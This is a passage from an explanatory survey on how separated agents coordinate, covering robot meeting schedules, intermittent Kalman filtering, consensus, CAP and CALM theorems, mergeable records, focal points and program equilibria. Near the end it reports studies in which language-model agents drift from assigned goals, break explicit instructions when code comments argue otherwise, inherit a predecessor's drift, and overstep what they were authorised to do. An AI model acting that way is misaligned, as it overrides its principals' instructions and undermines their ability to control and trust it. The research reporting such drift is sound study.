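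Errors accumulate when the model is wrong. If the modeled chance of a slip is 5 percent but mud raises the real chance to 30 percent, a robot will slip about six times in twenty moves when its partner expects one. The partner's simulation gets further ahead of the real robot with every step, and the algorithm doesn't correct it until contact returns. Errors also accumulate when a cliff is missing from both maps, as in the survey robots' valley.

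Agents whose goals differ have a reason to deviate from the plan between contacts. Imaginary play assumes the absent partner always follows the plan, so a mining company's robot that relied on it would predict that its competitor was still charting hazards even if the competitor had stopped.

Researchers have worked most on relaxing the assumption that an agent's model of its partner is correct. Bramblett, Gao and Bezzo (2023), in *Epistemic Prediction and Planning with Implicit Coordination for Multi-Robot Teams*, give every robot the same short list of ways a teammate might behave, in order of likelihood, such as normal speed, half speed and standstill. Each robot uses the list to predict where the others are and where they think it is. When contact is lost, every robot assumes the first entry. A robot that develops a fault follows the most likely entry it still can, so that its teammates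 will eventually look for it in the right place.

Every robot can calculate when two predicted positions should come within range of each other. If the two robots do not make contact then, at least one of them is not where it was predicted to be. Both move to the next entry on the list without communicating or knowing which of them is off course. After a set time without contact, the predicted positions also begin to move towards each other, so the robots converge on a meeting place that was not fixed in advance. Bramblett and colleagues tested the method in simulation and on ground vehicles. It depends on the designers having listed the fault, and on the robot still being able to move or at least be found.

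In *Epistemic Planning for Heterogeneous Robotic Systems* (2023), a robot that discovers something while out of contact updates its own model of the world but continues to assume that its absent teammates do not know about it. Otherwise, it would predict their behaviour from information they do not have.

### Arranging to meet

Predictions get worse the longer agents are out of contact, so teams on long missions also plan when to regain it. A meeting needs a place, a time and a list of participants. Robots exploring new ground have to choose the next meeting place before they know where their work will take them. They often choose the centre of the unexplored edges of the map, but those edges have usually moved by the time of the meeting.

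In the flexible schedule of Rossano and colleagues, whenever two robots are in contact, they estimate which unexplored areas each will work on next. They then look for two meeting points in sight of each other that minimise the longer of the two journeys from those areas. As the agreed time approaches, each robot looks for a route to the meeting that passes through unexplored places, and it recalculates after every stop. A robot skips the meeting if the detour is too long. If it arrives and finds nobody, it waits a while and leaves.

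In the worst quarter of the runs, this schedule's advantage over chance encounters widened by up to 13.6 percent, while its advantage over fixed meetings hardly changed. Rossano and colleagues attribute the wider advantage partly to the compulsory meetings, which prevent very long silences. They also suggest judging in advance whether chance encounters will be enough by calculating what share of all pairs of places on the map are in sight of each other. This share is low on large maps with many alternative routes. The flexible schedule saved 8.9 percent over chance encounters in a large urban neighbourhood, but only 3.1 percent in a small maze.

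Larger teams have to decide who meets whom. In *FlyKites* (2025), robots that explore for a human operator form a ring, and each has appointments only with its two neighbours. At each appointment, the pair agrees on when and where to meet next, and whether one of them should first go back to report to the operator. Six robots need six links, compared with fifteen if every pair had to meet, but news from one side of the ring has to pass through at least three meetings to reach the other. Robots that meet by chance exchange data but don't make a new appointment, because doing so every time would gradually turn the ring into a network in which every pair had to meet.

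*BodyGuards* (2026) applies a similar ring to robots that escort people through unknown ground. The robots revise their routes between appointments, so one with time to spare explores a bit more instead of waiting for its partner.

Agents can coordinate without fixed partners. In *Multi-agent Coordination Under Temporal Logic Tasks and Team-Wise Intermittent Communication*, Wang, Guo and Li (2023) let agents join and leave groups at irregular intervals, depending on how their own tasks are going. Each agent repeatedly adjusts its tasks and meetings in response to the others until none can improve its plan by changing it alone. This suits teams whose workload is hard to foresee, but an absent agent can predict less about its teammates than it could in a ring, since they may have rearranged their meetings while it was away.

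Any of these arrangements needs a rule for a missed meeting. *Path Planning Optimisation for SParse, AwaRe and Cooperative Networked Aerial Robot Teams* (2026) describes one system in which a robot that fails to meet the others goes back to exploring. That is sensible when a missed meeting results only in some duplicated mapping. If the team cannot continue without the missing robot's data, waiting or searching may be better.

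### Why planning for silence is hard

Imaginary play starts from a plan for agents in constant contact and adapts it to gaps in communication. Finding the best plan for agents that cannot communicate at all is much harder. Suppose a robot chooses between two actions at each of five steps, and sees one of two signals between steps. It can face 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 situations, so it has 2³¹ (about two billion) possible rules of behaviour. Two robots have about 4.6 × 10¹⁸ pairs of rules. With ten steps, there are 1,023 situations and about 10³⁰⁸ rules for each robot.

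Agents in constant contact can avoid most of this search by pooling what they have seen into one estimate of the state of the world and choosing the best joint action for it. Without contact, robot A's best action depends on what robot B will do, which depends on signals that A has not seen. The planner therefore has to consider both robots' complete sets of rules together.

Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, prove that this difficulty is unavoidable in general. Finding the best plan over a limited number of steps is NEXP-complete for two or more agents with partial views of the world. No algorithm can solve every such problem in polynomial time, and any algorithm most likely needs doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. Exponential time is enough for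 a single agent with a partial view, or for a team that shares everything it sees.

Their proof uses a puzzle about tiling a square floor. Given a set of tile types and rules for which types may lie side by side or one above the other, the task is to decide whether any arrangement covers the whole floor. The floor can be enormous even if its description is short, because thirty binary digits can specify a side of a billion tiles. Computer scientists already knew this puzzle to be NEXP-complete.

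Bernstein and colleagues turn the puzzle of tiling a floor into a game for two agents that cannot talk. Each agent sees one randomly chosen position on the floor and names a tile for it. They lose a point if they name different tiles for the same position, break a rule for neighbouring positions, or name the wrong tile for the top left corner. Neither knows which position the other has seen. If they could talk, they would compare positions and pick two tiles that fit. Without talking, they can be sure of never losing a point only if they both answer from the same valid tiling of the entire floor, so finding a perfect plan for the game means solving the puzzle.

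Communication does not always make the planning problem easier. According to *Efficient Multiagent Planning via Shared Action Suggestions* (2024), the problem reduces to the simpler shared one when messages are perfect and carry no penalty. When messages carry a penalty, the general problem is still NEXP-complete, since the agents must also work out what is worth sending. In *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, Goldman and Zilberstein (2011) identify special classes of easier problems, some solvable in polynomial time, and find that adding communication does not change the worst-case complexity of any class. Messages can still improve the team's performance.

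Settling for a nearly optimal plan helps more. *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing* (2023) shows that, under certain technical conditions, agents that regularly share suitable information can compute such a plan in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly worse than polynomial. If the information arrives one step late, the result requires a further condition, such as the world dividing into separate local states.

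Low-dependency planning avoids the worst of the difficulty by optimising a plan for full contact and only penalising dependence. It still requires listing every combination of the agents' states and actions. Karabag and colleagues needed 15,625 variables for two robots on the five-by-five grid, and a third robot would raise that to almost two million. Soudijani and Dimitrova needed between a few minutes and three hours on a laptop for three robots on small maps.

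*A Semi-Decentralized Approach to Multiagent Control* (Al-Husseini, Kochenderfer and Wray, 2026) combines these cases in one model. Each agent has a random waiting time until it can next share information, and agents whose waiting time is zero pool their memories and act as one. Agents are in constant contact if the waiting time is always zero, and completely isolated if it never reaches zero. Delayed messages and messages that carry a penalty fit in between. The waiting time can also depend on what the agents do, which most earlier models leave out. The researchers tried their exact planning algorithm on four standard small problems and on a medical evacuation by aircraft and boats. Because an aircraft's actions can affect its waiting time, the algorithm can weigh the time the aircraft loses by flying to where its radio works against the value of what it could then tell the boats.

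## Repairing shared information when contact returns

An aircraft that has been out of radio range usually returns with a different picture of the world from its teammates'. Drift is the growing difference in what separated agents believe or want. Resynchronisation is what agents do to realign their information, plans or values when they regain contact.

Beliefs drift in two ways. An estimate of something that changes, such as the size of a dust storm, becomes less accurate with time even if no agent edits it, so agents need fresh observations to correct it. Copies of a shared record, such as a list of hazards, start to differ only when an agent edits one of them, so agents need a rule for combining edits.

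### How often an estimate needs fresh data

Suppose a distant mast measures the width of a dust storm and radios a reading to a robot at every step. Each reading arrives with probability λ, independently of the others. The storm's width grows by a factor of *a* per step, plus or minus a random disturbance, so any error in the robot's estimate is also multiplied by *a*.

Sinopoli, Schenato and colleagues (2004), in *Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations*, worked out how large λ has to be. A Kalman filter is the standard method for combining a model's predictions with noisy measurements, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Let P be the average squared error of the estimate and Q the variance of the disturbance. A step without a reading turns P into a²P + Q. At best, a reading wipes out the old error and leaves only Q, so the average after the next step is at least

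(1−λ)a²P + Q.

If (1−λ)a² is 1 or more, this grows without limit. The average can therefore stay bounded only if

λ > 1 − 1/a².

For a single quantity, this condition is also sufficient, because even a noisy reading limits the error, however large it has become. With a = 1.2, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.44, or about 0.31, so the robot needs to receive more than about 31 percent of the readings.

Below the threshold, rare long silences dominate the average squared error. A silence of k steps has probability (1−λ)ᵏ and multiplies the squared error by a²ᵏ. At λ = 0.2, when 20 percent of readings arrive, a silence of twenty steps has a probability of about 1.2 percent but multiplies the squared error by about 1,470, so it adds about 17 times the original squared error to the average. A silence of thirty steps is rarer but adds about 70 times the original. At λ = 0.4, longer silences add less than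 shorter ones.

A link just above the threshold still leaves a large error. With Q = 1, the average squared error is at least 1/(1 − (1−λ)a²), which is 3.6 at λ = 0.5, 15.6 at λ = 0.35 and 156 at λ = 0.31.

The threshold also depends on the measure of error. *Geometric remarks on Kalman filtering with intermittent observations* (2009) shows that the average size of the error has a different critical probability from the average squared error. By the same argument about long silences, the critical probability for the average size is 1 − 1/a, or about 0.17 for a = 1.2. A robot that receives 20 percent of readings will therefore have a finite average error but an infinite average squared error. That may be acceptable if a very bad estimate does little more harm than a bad one, but not if a very bad estimate sends the robot into the storm.

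Regular contact works better than random contact at the same average rate. If every fifth reading is certain to arrive, the robot again gets 20 percent of them, but an old error can grow only about 2.5-fold before the next reading. Blackouts make things worse because they bunch the losses together. The formula assumes independent losses, so a link with long blackouts can deliver well over 31 percent of readings and still be inadequate.

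After a long silence, the robot should give a new reading more weight because its own prediction has become less reliable. Sinopoli and colleagues compare their filter that does this with one that gives every reading the same weight. In their example with a growth factor of 1.25, the adaptive filter needs 36 percent of readings to arrive. A filter with a fixed weight chosen for a perfect link would need about 45 percent, according to their formula.

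When several quantities affect one another, the 2004 paper gives only upper and lower bounds on the threshold, except in special cases. *Towards Finding the Critical Value for Kalman Filtering with Intermittent Observations* (Mo and Sinopoli, 2010) gives the exact value for a much wider class of systems. Quantities whose errors shrink by themselves have no threshold.

### Agreeing without all meeting at once

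Separated robots may also need to agree on an estimate of a quantity that doesn't change, such as the depth of a crater. They can do this even if the whole team is never in contact at once.

Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, study agents that move at the same speed and repeatedly turn to the average of their own heading and their neighbours' headings. An agent's neighbours change as the group moves. They prove that all headings converge to one value, even if most agents are out of contact at any given moment, as long as time can be divided into consecutive periods, none longer than some fixed limit, and the links within each period together connect the whole group.

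Suppose robots A, B and C estimate the crater's depth at 30, 36 and 42 metres. A meets B, then B meets C, and the cycle repeats, so A and C never meet. At each meeting, both robots adopt the average of their estimates.

| | A | B | C | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 36 | 42 | 12 |
| A meets B | 33 | 33 | 42 | 9 |
| B meets C | 33 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 4.5 |
| A meets B | 35.25 | 35.25 | 37.5 | 2.25 |
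| B meets C | 35.25 | 36.375 | 36.375 | 1.125 |

After the first cycle, each further cycle cuts the largest difference to a quarter of its previous size, and all three estimates approach 36. If the robots met half as often, their estimates would take twice as long to converge on the same value. If C permanently stopped meeting the others, A and B would still agree, but C would keep its own estimate.

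The robots reach the average of their starting estimates here because they meet in pairs. In larger meetings the average can shift. If B is in contact with A and C at once, but A and C cannot hear each other, starting estimates of 30, 36 and 48 become 33, 38 and 42, and their average falls from 38 to about 37.7. Averaging also gives good and bad measurements of the crater equal weight. Jadbabaie and colleagues offer a remedy in a version with a leader that never changes its heading. The others converge on that heading if links to the leader, direct or through other agents, recur often enough. If A has measured the crater with a laser and holds its estimate at 30, C will approach 30 without ever meeting A.

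Moreau (2005) extended the conditions for convergence in *Stability of multiagent systems with time-dependent communication links*. Angeli and Bliman's *Extension of a result by Moreau on stability of leaderless multi-agent systems* added message delays of any length up to a fixed limit. Halpern and Moses showed that uncertain delays can keep two machines from ever reaching common knowledge, but such delays do not stop estimates from converging, because the robots' estimates only have to end up close together and no robot has to detect that this has happened.

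### Consistency or availability

Most records cannot be averaged. If one copy of a log lists a sample slot as robot A's and another lists it as robot B's, the two entries have no useful average.

A network partition is a break in communication between groups of machines in a distributed database. In 2000, the computer scientist Eric Brewer proposed that no shared record can guarantee both consistency and availability during a partition. His proposal became known as the CAP theorem. Consistency means that every answer is one a single, up-to-date copy could have given, and availability means that every request eventually gets an answer.

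Gilbert and Lynch summarise the proof in *Perspectives on the CAP Theorem*. Suppose the link between two machines has failed. A client writes either v₁ or v₂ to the first machine, and another client then asks the second machine for the current value. The second machine has received nothing in either case, so it cannot determine which value is right. It can answer and risk being wrong, or wait and perhaps never answer. If there is no limit on delays, the same problem arises even when no message is lost, because the second machine cannot distinguish a slow link from a failed one.

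The theorem allows one system to make different choices between consistency and availability. Google's Chubby, which manages locks on shared files, gives up availability during a partition. Web caches, which keep copies of pages near their readers, give up consistency, since a slightly old page does little harm. Gilbert and Lynch also describe designs that adjust the balance as circumstances change. An airline can sell seats from an old count while the plane is nearly empty, but needs fresher data as the plane fills. A system can also set a maximum age for its data, such as an hour, and refuse to answer once the data are older.

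### Records that merge

Agents can edit their own copies of some records freely and combine them later. *Conflict-free Replicated Data Types* (Shapiro, Preguiça and colleagues, 2011) defines data structures that accept updates without synchronisation, and proves that all copies converge once they have the same updates, despite any number of failures.

The simplest example is a list of hazards that robots add to but never remove from. When two robots meet, they take the union of their lists. The order of the meetings doesn't affect the result, nor does receiving the same list twice.

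Deletion needs more care, because if one robot adds a hazard and another deletes it, robots that receive the two changes in different orders may end up with different lists. The usual solution is to keep one set of added items and another of deleted items, and never remove anything from either. The current list is everything in the first set that is not in the second. Each addition gets its own identifier, so a robot can record a new rockfall in a place where an earlier one was cleared.

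Robots can also merge totals if each one keeps a separate count for every member of the team. Suppose A has collected 3 samples and last heard that B had 2, while B has collected 5 and last heard that A had 1. Taking the larger count for each robot gives 3 and 5, for a total of 8. Adding the two robots' totals would give 5 + 6 = 11 and count some samples twice.

Merging makes the copies identical but does not correct errors in them. If one robot recorded a gully as clear and the other recorded it as blocked, the merged record contains both entries, and the team still has to decide which to believe.

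### Which tasks need no coordination

The CALM theorem ("consistency as logical monotonicity") identifies the tasks that agents can complete correctly without waiting for one another. In *Keeping CALM*, Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019) call a program P monotonic if more input can only add to its output, meaning that P(S) is contained in P(T) whenever input S is contained in input T. According to the theorem, a program has a consistent implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic. Consistency here is weaker than in the CAP theorem. The final outcome must not depend on the order in which messages arrive, but answers may be out of date along the way.

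Detecting deadlocks and clearing unused memory in a distributed computer system illustrate the difference. A deadlock occurs when two jobs are each waiting for the other. Once the machines have found one, no later report can overturn that finding, so any machine can announce it. Clearing unused memory is harder because a machine may delete an object only if no other machine still refers to it, and a late message can reveal that one does.

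The same distinction applies to mapping robots. A robot that has pieced together a passable route from its own and others' reports can announce it at once, as long as the ground doesn't change. It cannot safely announce that no route exists until it has heard from every teammate, because one behind a ridge may have found the missing section. Hellerstein and Alvaro point out that even a machine that already has all the data must check with the others, since it can't otherwise know that nothing is missing.

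Researchers led by Tom Ameloot proved the theorem for a particular model of database programs. *A Preliminary Model of Coordination-free Consistency* (Li and Lee, 2025) proves it in a simpler model that separates coordination from computation. *Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends it to tasks that allow more than one correct answer and derives the CAP theorem from that extension. Hellerstein's central concept is a commitment, an irrevocable decision that rules out a possible outcome and leaves no other possible outcome that includes it.

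In one of Hellerstein's examples, three voters choose between a and b. After two votes for a, a counter can announce the winner without waiting for the third ballot. After one vote for each, it can announce "no majority yet", because no later result will contradict that. If it announces "no majority" as the final result, it is treating the voting as closed, and a late ballot will contradict it. Agents that report during a gap in contact can use the same distinction. "No hazards found by two o'clock" remains true whatever a teammate reports later, but a later report could show that "the gully is safe" is false.

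### Allotting the last unit

Suppose a return capsule has room for one more rock sample and two separated robots each have a good one. If both add their samples to a list of candidates, the lists can easily be merged later. If each robot instead assigns the slot to its own sample, both decisions can't be carried out, whatever messages the robots exchange later.

The robots can wait for contact and risk missing the launch, or they can decide before separating that A owns the slot. Hellerstein shows that a choice with a single owner needs no coordination during a partition, because nobody else can make a conflicting one. But B then cannot use the slot even if A has broken down. Ownership is also not enough when a decision involves two owners. If A controls the slot and B controls the only loading crane, A may give the slot to one sample while B reserves the crane for the other, and neither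 sample will fly.

When there are more units, the robots can divide them in advance, so that with six slots, each can fill three without checking with the other. But one robot may run out while the other has slots to spare, so contact becomes most valuable when the supply is nearly gone, as with the airline's last seats.

| Record | During the gap | When contact returns |
|---|---|---|
| List of hazards | Both robots add freely | Take the union |
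| Number of samples | Each robot counts its own | Take the larger count for each robot, then add |
| Condition of a gully | Both record dated sightings | Keep both and compare the evidence |
| Last capsule slot | Only the owner assigns it | Copy the owner's decision |

### What a reconnection message should contain

Agents that use imaginary play need to send only their current states, but agents that have edited shared records or made decisions for the team must also send some history.

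Agents should list what they did, with an identifier for each action, so that receiving the same message twice doesn't make an action count twice. They should also give the time of each action and the last update they had received from each teammate by then. Suppose B marks a gully as blocked at 2:05 and A marks it as clear at 2:10. If A had seen B's entry, A's may be a correction, but if not, A may have looked at a different part of the gully. In that case, a rule that keeps only the latest entry would erase B's accurate report of a rockfall.

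The message should state what information each conclusion is based on. Otherwise, if B tells C about the rockfall, C tells A, and A later reports it back to B, B could mistake it for a second sighting. A direct measurement should include its likely error so the recipient knows how much weight to give it. An agent should also flag any conclusion it drew from hearing nothing, such as "nobody has surveyed this slope", since the new messages may overturn it.

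Agents should list their promises to others separately, because merging records does not undo what people or machines have done in reliance on those promises. If A has told a laboratory that its sample will fly, and the laboratory has thrown away its spare, reassigning the sample's slot harms the laboratory. B needs to know whom A told, what A promised and by when. If the link may fail again at any moment, the agents should send promises first, since conflicts between promises usually become harder to repair the longer others act on them.

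Finally, the recipient needs to know whether it has everything. Hellerstein and Alvaro describe an online shop whose servers may receive a customer's order before some of the changes to the basket. The customer's computer sends the order with a list of all earlier basket changes, and each server waits until it has received every change on the list. Likewise, a robot can end its report with a list of the report's entries, so that its partner does not seal the capsule before it has them all.

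## Coordinating without messages: focal points, copies and drifting values

If agents never regain contact, they cannot compare records and have to predict each other from what they shared before they separated. Suppose two survey robots permanently lose their radios and have no agreed meeting place. They have the same map, and each wants to go where the other will go. If the map shows forty similar boulders and one abandoned lander, both will probably drive to the lander.

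### Focal points

The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that stands out to everyone for reasons other than its payoff. For example, two people might win a prize only if they name the same number from 1 to 100. Of the 10,000 possible pairs of answers, 100 win. Standard game theory gives no reason to prefer one winning pair over another, but people often choose 1, 50 or 100.

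In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than 20 language models could coordinate in this way. They reused two sets of 14 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question had three versions, in which respondents picked an option, guessed what a partner had picked, or tried to coordinate with a partner. In the coordination version, both scored only if their answers matched. The models answered each question 90 times, with the options in three random orders.

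The coordination index is the probability that two respondents drawn at random gave the same answer. If mⱼ of n respondents chose option j, it is

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1)).

Multiplying by the number of options gives a normalised index, which is about 1 for random answers and, with five options, 5 for complete agreement. If 30 of 50 people choose one option and five choose each of the other four, the index is 950/2,450, or about 0.39, and the normalised index is 1.94. These are the normalised averages for people and for two families of models:

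| | People | Llama models | Qwen models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, pick | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
| Amsterdam, coordinate | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, pick | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, coordinate | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

People spread their answers almost at random when they were only picking, but converged when they had a reason to. The models gave similar answers even when not asked to coordinate, so much of their success comes from being alike rather than from anticipating a partner. When Aharon and colleagues pooled answers from several model families, the models still did about as well as people in Amsterdam but clearly worse than people in Nottingham. Models from a single family coordinated better because their answers varied less. According to the paper's text, people in Nottingham still did better than each individual family, although the averages above put Llama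 first.

The models did worst where the obvious answer depended on everyday human preferences. When asked to coordinate on one of five prizes, people overwhelmingly chose money and scored 4.33, while the models tended to choose chocolate and scored 2.71. Given the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000, most people guessed that a partner would choose 2000, but many models chose 1979 because it is the only prime number.

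The researchers ran GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning settings, and found that more reasoning did not clearly improve coordination and sometimes made it worse. The larger model often reasoned at length and then chose the first option on the list, which fails if the partner's list is in a different order. More reasoning likely did not help because both agents must reach the same conclusion, and a longer argument gives them more chances to diverge.

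Telling the models that they and their partners came from Nottingham raised their scores to human level or above. On a question about times of the week, they nearly always chose Saturday night, as people had. The hint did not help them choose among Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. When told to pick the odd one out, they settled on Ontario and scored 2.86, almost the same as people's 2.88. But people had chosen Florida, so a person paired with a model would usually have failed to match. When the task was to coordinate, mixing GPT-oss-120B's answers with people's lowered the normalised index by 0.54 in Amsterdam and 0.87 in Nottingham, compared with people alone.

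Focal points can also help when interests partly conflict. In a game called the Bargaining Table, two players separately choose which of them should get each disc on a board. If they agree, that player gets the disc's value, and otherwise both lose a fifth of it. Giving each disc to the nearer player is an obvious way to divide the discs. Pairs of people earned about 51 points between them, and a language model paired with recorded human choices earned about 61. Two players who each claimed everything lost about 42.

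Aharon and colleagues also gave models maps of 65 real incidents and asked where a missing hiker would turn up. Prompts about landmarks and human movement reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall, but by 170 metres (from 2,580) in the 36 cases where another model judged that the hiker had ended up somewhere distinctive. That model had seen the true location, so a searcher would not know in advance which cases these were.

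### Playing against a copy

A focal point does not solve the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who correctly predicts that its partner will cooperate still gains by defecting. Similarity between the players might help more. Suppose the two mining companies have bought identical robots that run the same program, make no random choices and receive the same inputs. The robots must then make the same choice, so neither can exploit the other. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect.

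Hofstadter (1983), in *Dilemmas for Superrational Thinkers, Leading Up to a Luring Lottery*, set puzzles for players he called superrational. As Fourny (2017) explains, a superrational player facing another in a symmetric game assumes that both will choose the same strategy, and takes this into account when choosing. In a prisoner's dilemma where each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, two superrational players therefore cooperate.

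The players need not be exact copies. If a robot believes that its partner will match its choice with probability r, whatever that choice is, it expects 3r from cooperating and r + 5(1−r) from defecting. Cooperating looks better when r is above 5/7, or about 0.71.

Causal decision theorists reject this calculation. They hold that an agent should judge an act only by what it causes, and one robot's choice does not cause the other's. Whatever the other robot does, a robot does better by defecting. Lewis's *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) argues that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same puzzle. In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take a closed box alone or take it along with a visible thousand dollars. A predictor has already put a million dollars in the box if it expected the agent to leave the thousand, and nothing if it did not. In the prisoner's dilemma,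 each prisoner's choice serves as the prediction of the other's. Lewis thought it rational to take the thousand, and therefore to defect, because the agent's choice cannot change what is already in the box.

Leslie (1991) replied with a case in which an agent has an exact double in another part of the universe. If the agent throws a stone, the double is certain to throw one too. Leslie called this "quasi-causing" the double's act, and held that it is as good as real causation for getting things done. The dispute is over whether an agent should consider everything its choice guarantees or only what the choice causes. If both robots are convinced by Lewis, they defect and get 1 each. A causal decision theorist attributes this result to a bad situation rather than bad reasoning.

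This dispute matters when each robot deliberates for itself or each company can change its own robot's program. It does not arise for a designer who writes one program for both robots. Changing that program changes how both robots act, so even a causal decision theorist would write one that cooperates with its copy.

Being identical can also make coordination harder. Identical robots that receive the same inputs cannot go to different valleys unless something distinguishes them, such as a different number painted on each before departure.

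### Reading the partner's program

Agents with different owners can coordinate better if each knows the other's code. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a game in which each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then chooses an action. Two programs form a program equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) gives the simplest cooperative program. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself, and otherwise defects. If both companies submit it, both robots cooperate, but if only one does, its robot defects. The test fails if the programs differ by a single character, even if they would behave identically.

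Caspar Oesterheld proposed a less brittle program in 2019. It cooperates at once with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the simulated action. If both robots run this program, each simulation may start another, but the chain eventually reaches a program that cooperates at once, and that cooperation passes back up the chain. At ε = 0.05, the chain has 20 programs on average. A company whose program always defects gets 5 with probability 0.05 and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1.2, compared with the 3 it would get by cooperating.

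Another approach is to use a program that cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, different programs of this type also cooperate with one another, so two companies would not have to choose the same program.

Companies seldom show each other all their code. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) shows that a single number measuring how different two programs are can be enough for them to cooperate. In its example, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player chooses a threshold and cooperates if the difference it observes is no greater than that threshold. The observed difference is the gap between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 1.

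If both thresholds are 1, both players always cooperate. If one player lowers its threshold to 0.9, it defects a fifth of the time, but the gap of 0.1 also makes the other player defect a tenth of the time. This lowers the first player's average payoff from 3 to 2.9. Learning to cooperate this way is harder. Programs that started at random and repeatedly adapted to each other generally ended up defecting, while programs that first practised cooperating with copies of themselves reached partial cooperation.

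### How separation undermines similarity

All these methods use information from before the agents lost contact, and it can go out of date:

| Method | What agents need before separating | What can undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Focal point | The same options and a similar sense of what stands out | New maps or experiences |
| Cooperation between copies | The same decision procedure, and knowledge that they share it | Learning, updates or different inputs |
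| Program equilibrium | Each other's code, and assurance that it is the code in use | A change to either program |
| Similarity signal | A trustworthy measure of difference | Changes after the measurement |

If one robot in the threshold example drifts from 1 to 0.8 and both still observe the difference, cooperation weakens gradually: the unchanged robot cooperates 80 percent of the time and the other 60 percent. If they rely on a measurement from before the drift, the unchanged robot keeps cooperating, with no warning that its partner has become less reliable.

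Drift in agents' goals is harder to repair than the drift of information described earlier, because an agent whose goals have changed may not want the old ones back. It is also hard to measure in language models, since two runs of the same model usually differ even without drift. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) therefore counts a difference as drift only if it exceeds the difference between independent runs of the same agent.

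### Measured drift in language models

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund and ran each test 20 times. In one test, they told a model to minimise carbon emissions, but only after building up the fund by maximising profits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to minimising emissions even after 64 steps of profit-seeking, or more than 90,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). Its only lapse was a slight failure to sell old high-emission shares. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps.

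Length alone explained little of this drift, since most models drifted much less when the researchers replaced the profit-seeking phase with meaningless filler of the same length. Long records of repeated behaviour seemed to make the models more likely to continue it, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

Newer models did better in the same simulation. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) reported almost no drift over 30 steps in any model except GPT-4o mini, despite messages urging the models to change course. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued in the wrong direction, and across all the takeover tests only GPT-5.1 resisted consistently. In a simulated emergency room, most models recovered after taking over from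 a drifted model in the same way. An agent that sends its full history on reconnection may therefore pass on its drift. A plain report of facts and promises may be safer.

Copies can diverge quickly if their surroundings differ. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models 12 programming tasks in a row, with ten runs per condition. One condition required the models to export user records without anonymising them. GPT-5 mini complied when the code was neutral, but broke the instruction almost every time when comments in the code contained arguments for privacy. Another condition required the models to put speed ahead of security, while the comments contained arguments for security. GPT-5 mini followed this instruction at first but broke it in every run by the ninth task, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1 rarely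 broke it. The models mostly drifted towards values, such as security and privacy, that their training had probably already favoured.

Copies in the same surroundings may drift together. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tested whether agents did only what they were allowed to do, running each task four times. If a model overstepped at least once on a task, it overstepped in about 83 to 86 percent of that task's runs on average. Copies that drifted this way would still be able to predict each other, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is still doing what its owner wanted.

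Contact can itself cause drift. Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026), in *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, assigned groups of ten agents firm positions for or against electric-car subsidies. Without discussion, every agent in the five models tested stayed on its assigned side for 20 rounds. With discussion, 40 percent of the Claude Opus 5 agents changed sides, while the GPT-4.1 agents kept to theirs. In groups with a wider mix of opinions, views also changed without discussion. Their spread shrank from 0.47 to 0.14 among Claude Opus 5 agents and grew from 0.47 to 0.60 among GPT-4.1 agents. *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026) also found that drift in conversation varied by model. On its strict measure, values shifted in 1.9 percent of simulated people with GPT-4o and 6.4 percent with Gemma-4-E4B.

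Drift need not build up steadily. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models kept their usual assistant manner during long programming sessions, for example by declining to name a favourite programming language. On one session of 9,643 steps, 17 of 23 models shifted by at least 0.3 points on a 0-to-3 scale. Across 57 sessions, the shift was already present at the first checkpoint and then declined slightly. A reminder of about 78 tokens restored the usual manner in nearly all models. The size of the shift depended heavily on which model scored it, and changes of manner matter less than changes of goal.

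None of these experiments separated two copies for a long time and then compared them. Their results suggest that surroundings and past behaviour matter more than time apart, so a fixed schedule of contact may be too frequent for copies doing the same work and too rare for copies facing different pressures. Unlike people, copies of a language model can be scheduled by their owner to restart from their original instructions at an agreed time without exchanging messages, as long as nobody retrains them. Restarting erases what a copy has learned, except for any facts it has recorded separately.

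### Freezing values or staying close

Civilisations in different star systems would have a harder version of the problem. Sending a question to Alpha Centauri, the nearest system, and getting an answer would take nearly nine years. The same exchange with the Andromeda galaxy would take about five million years.

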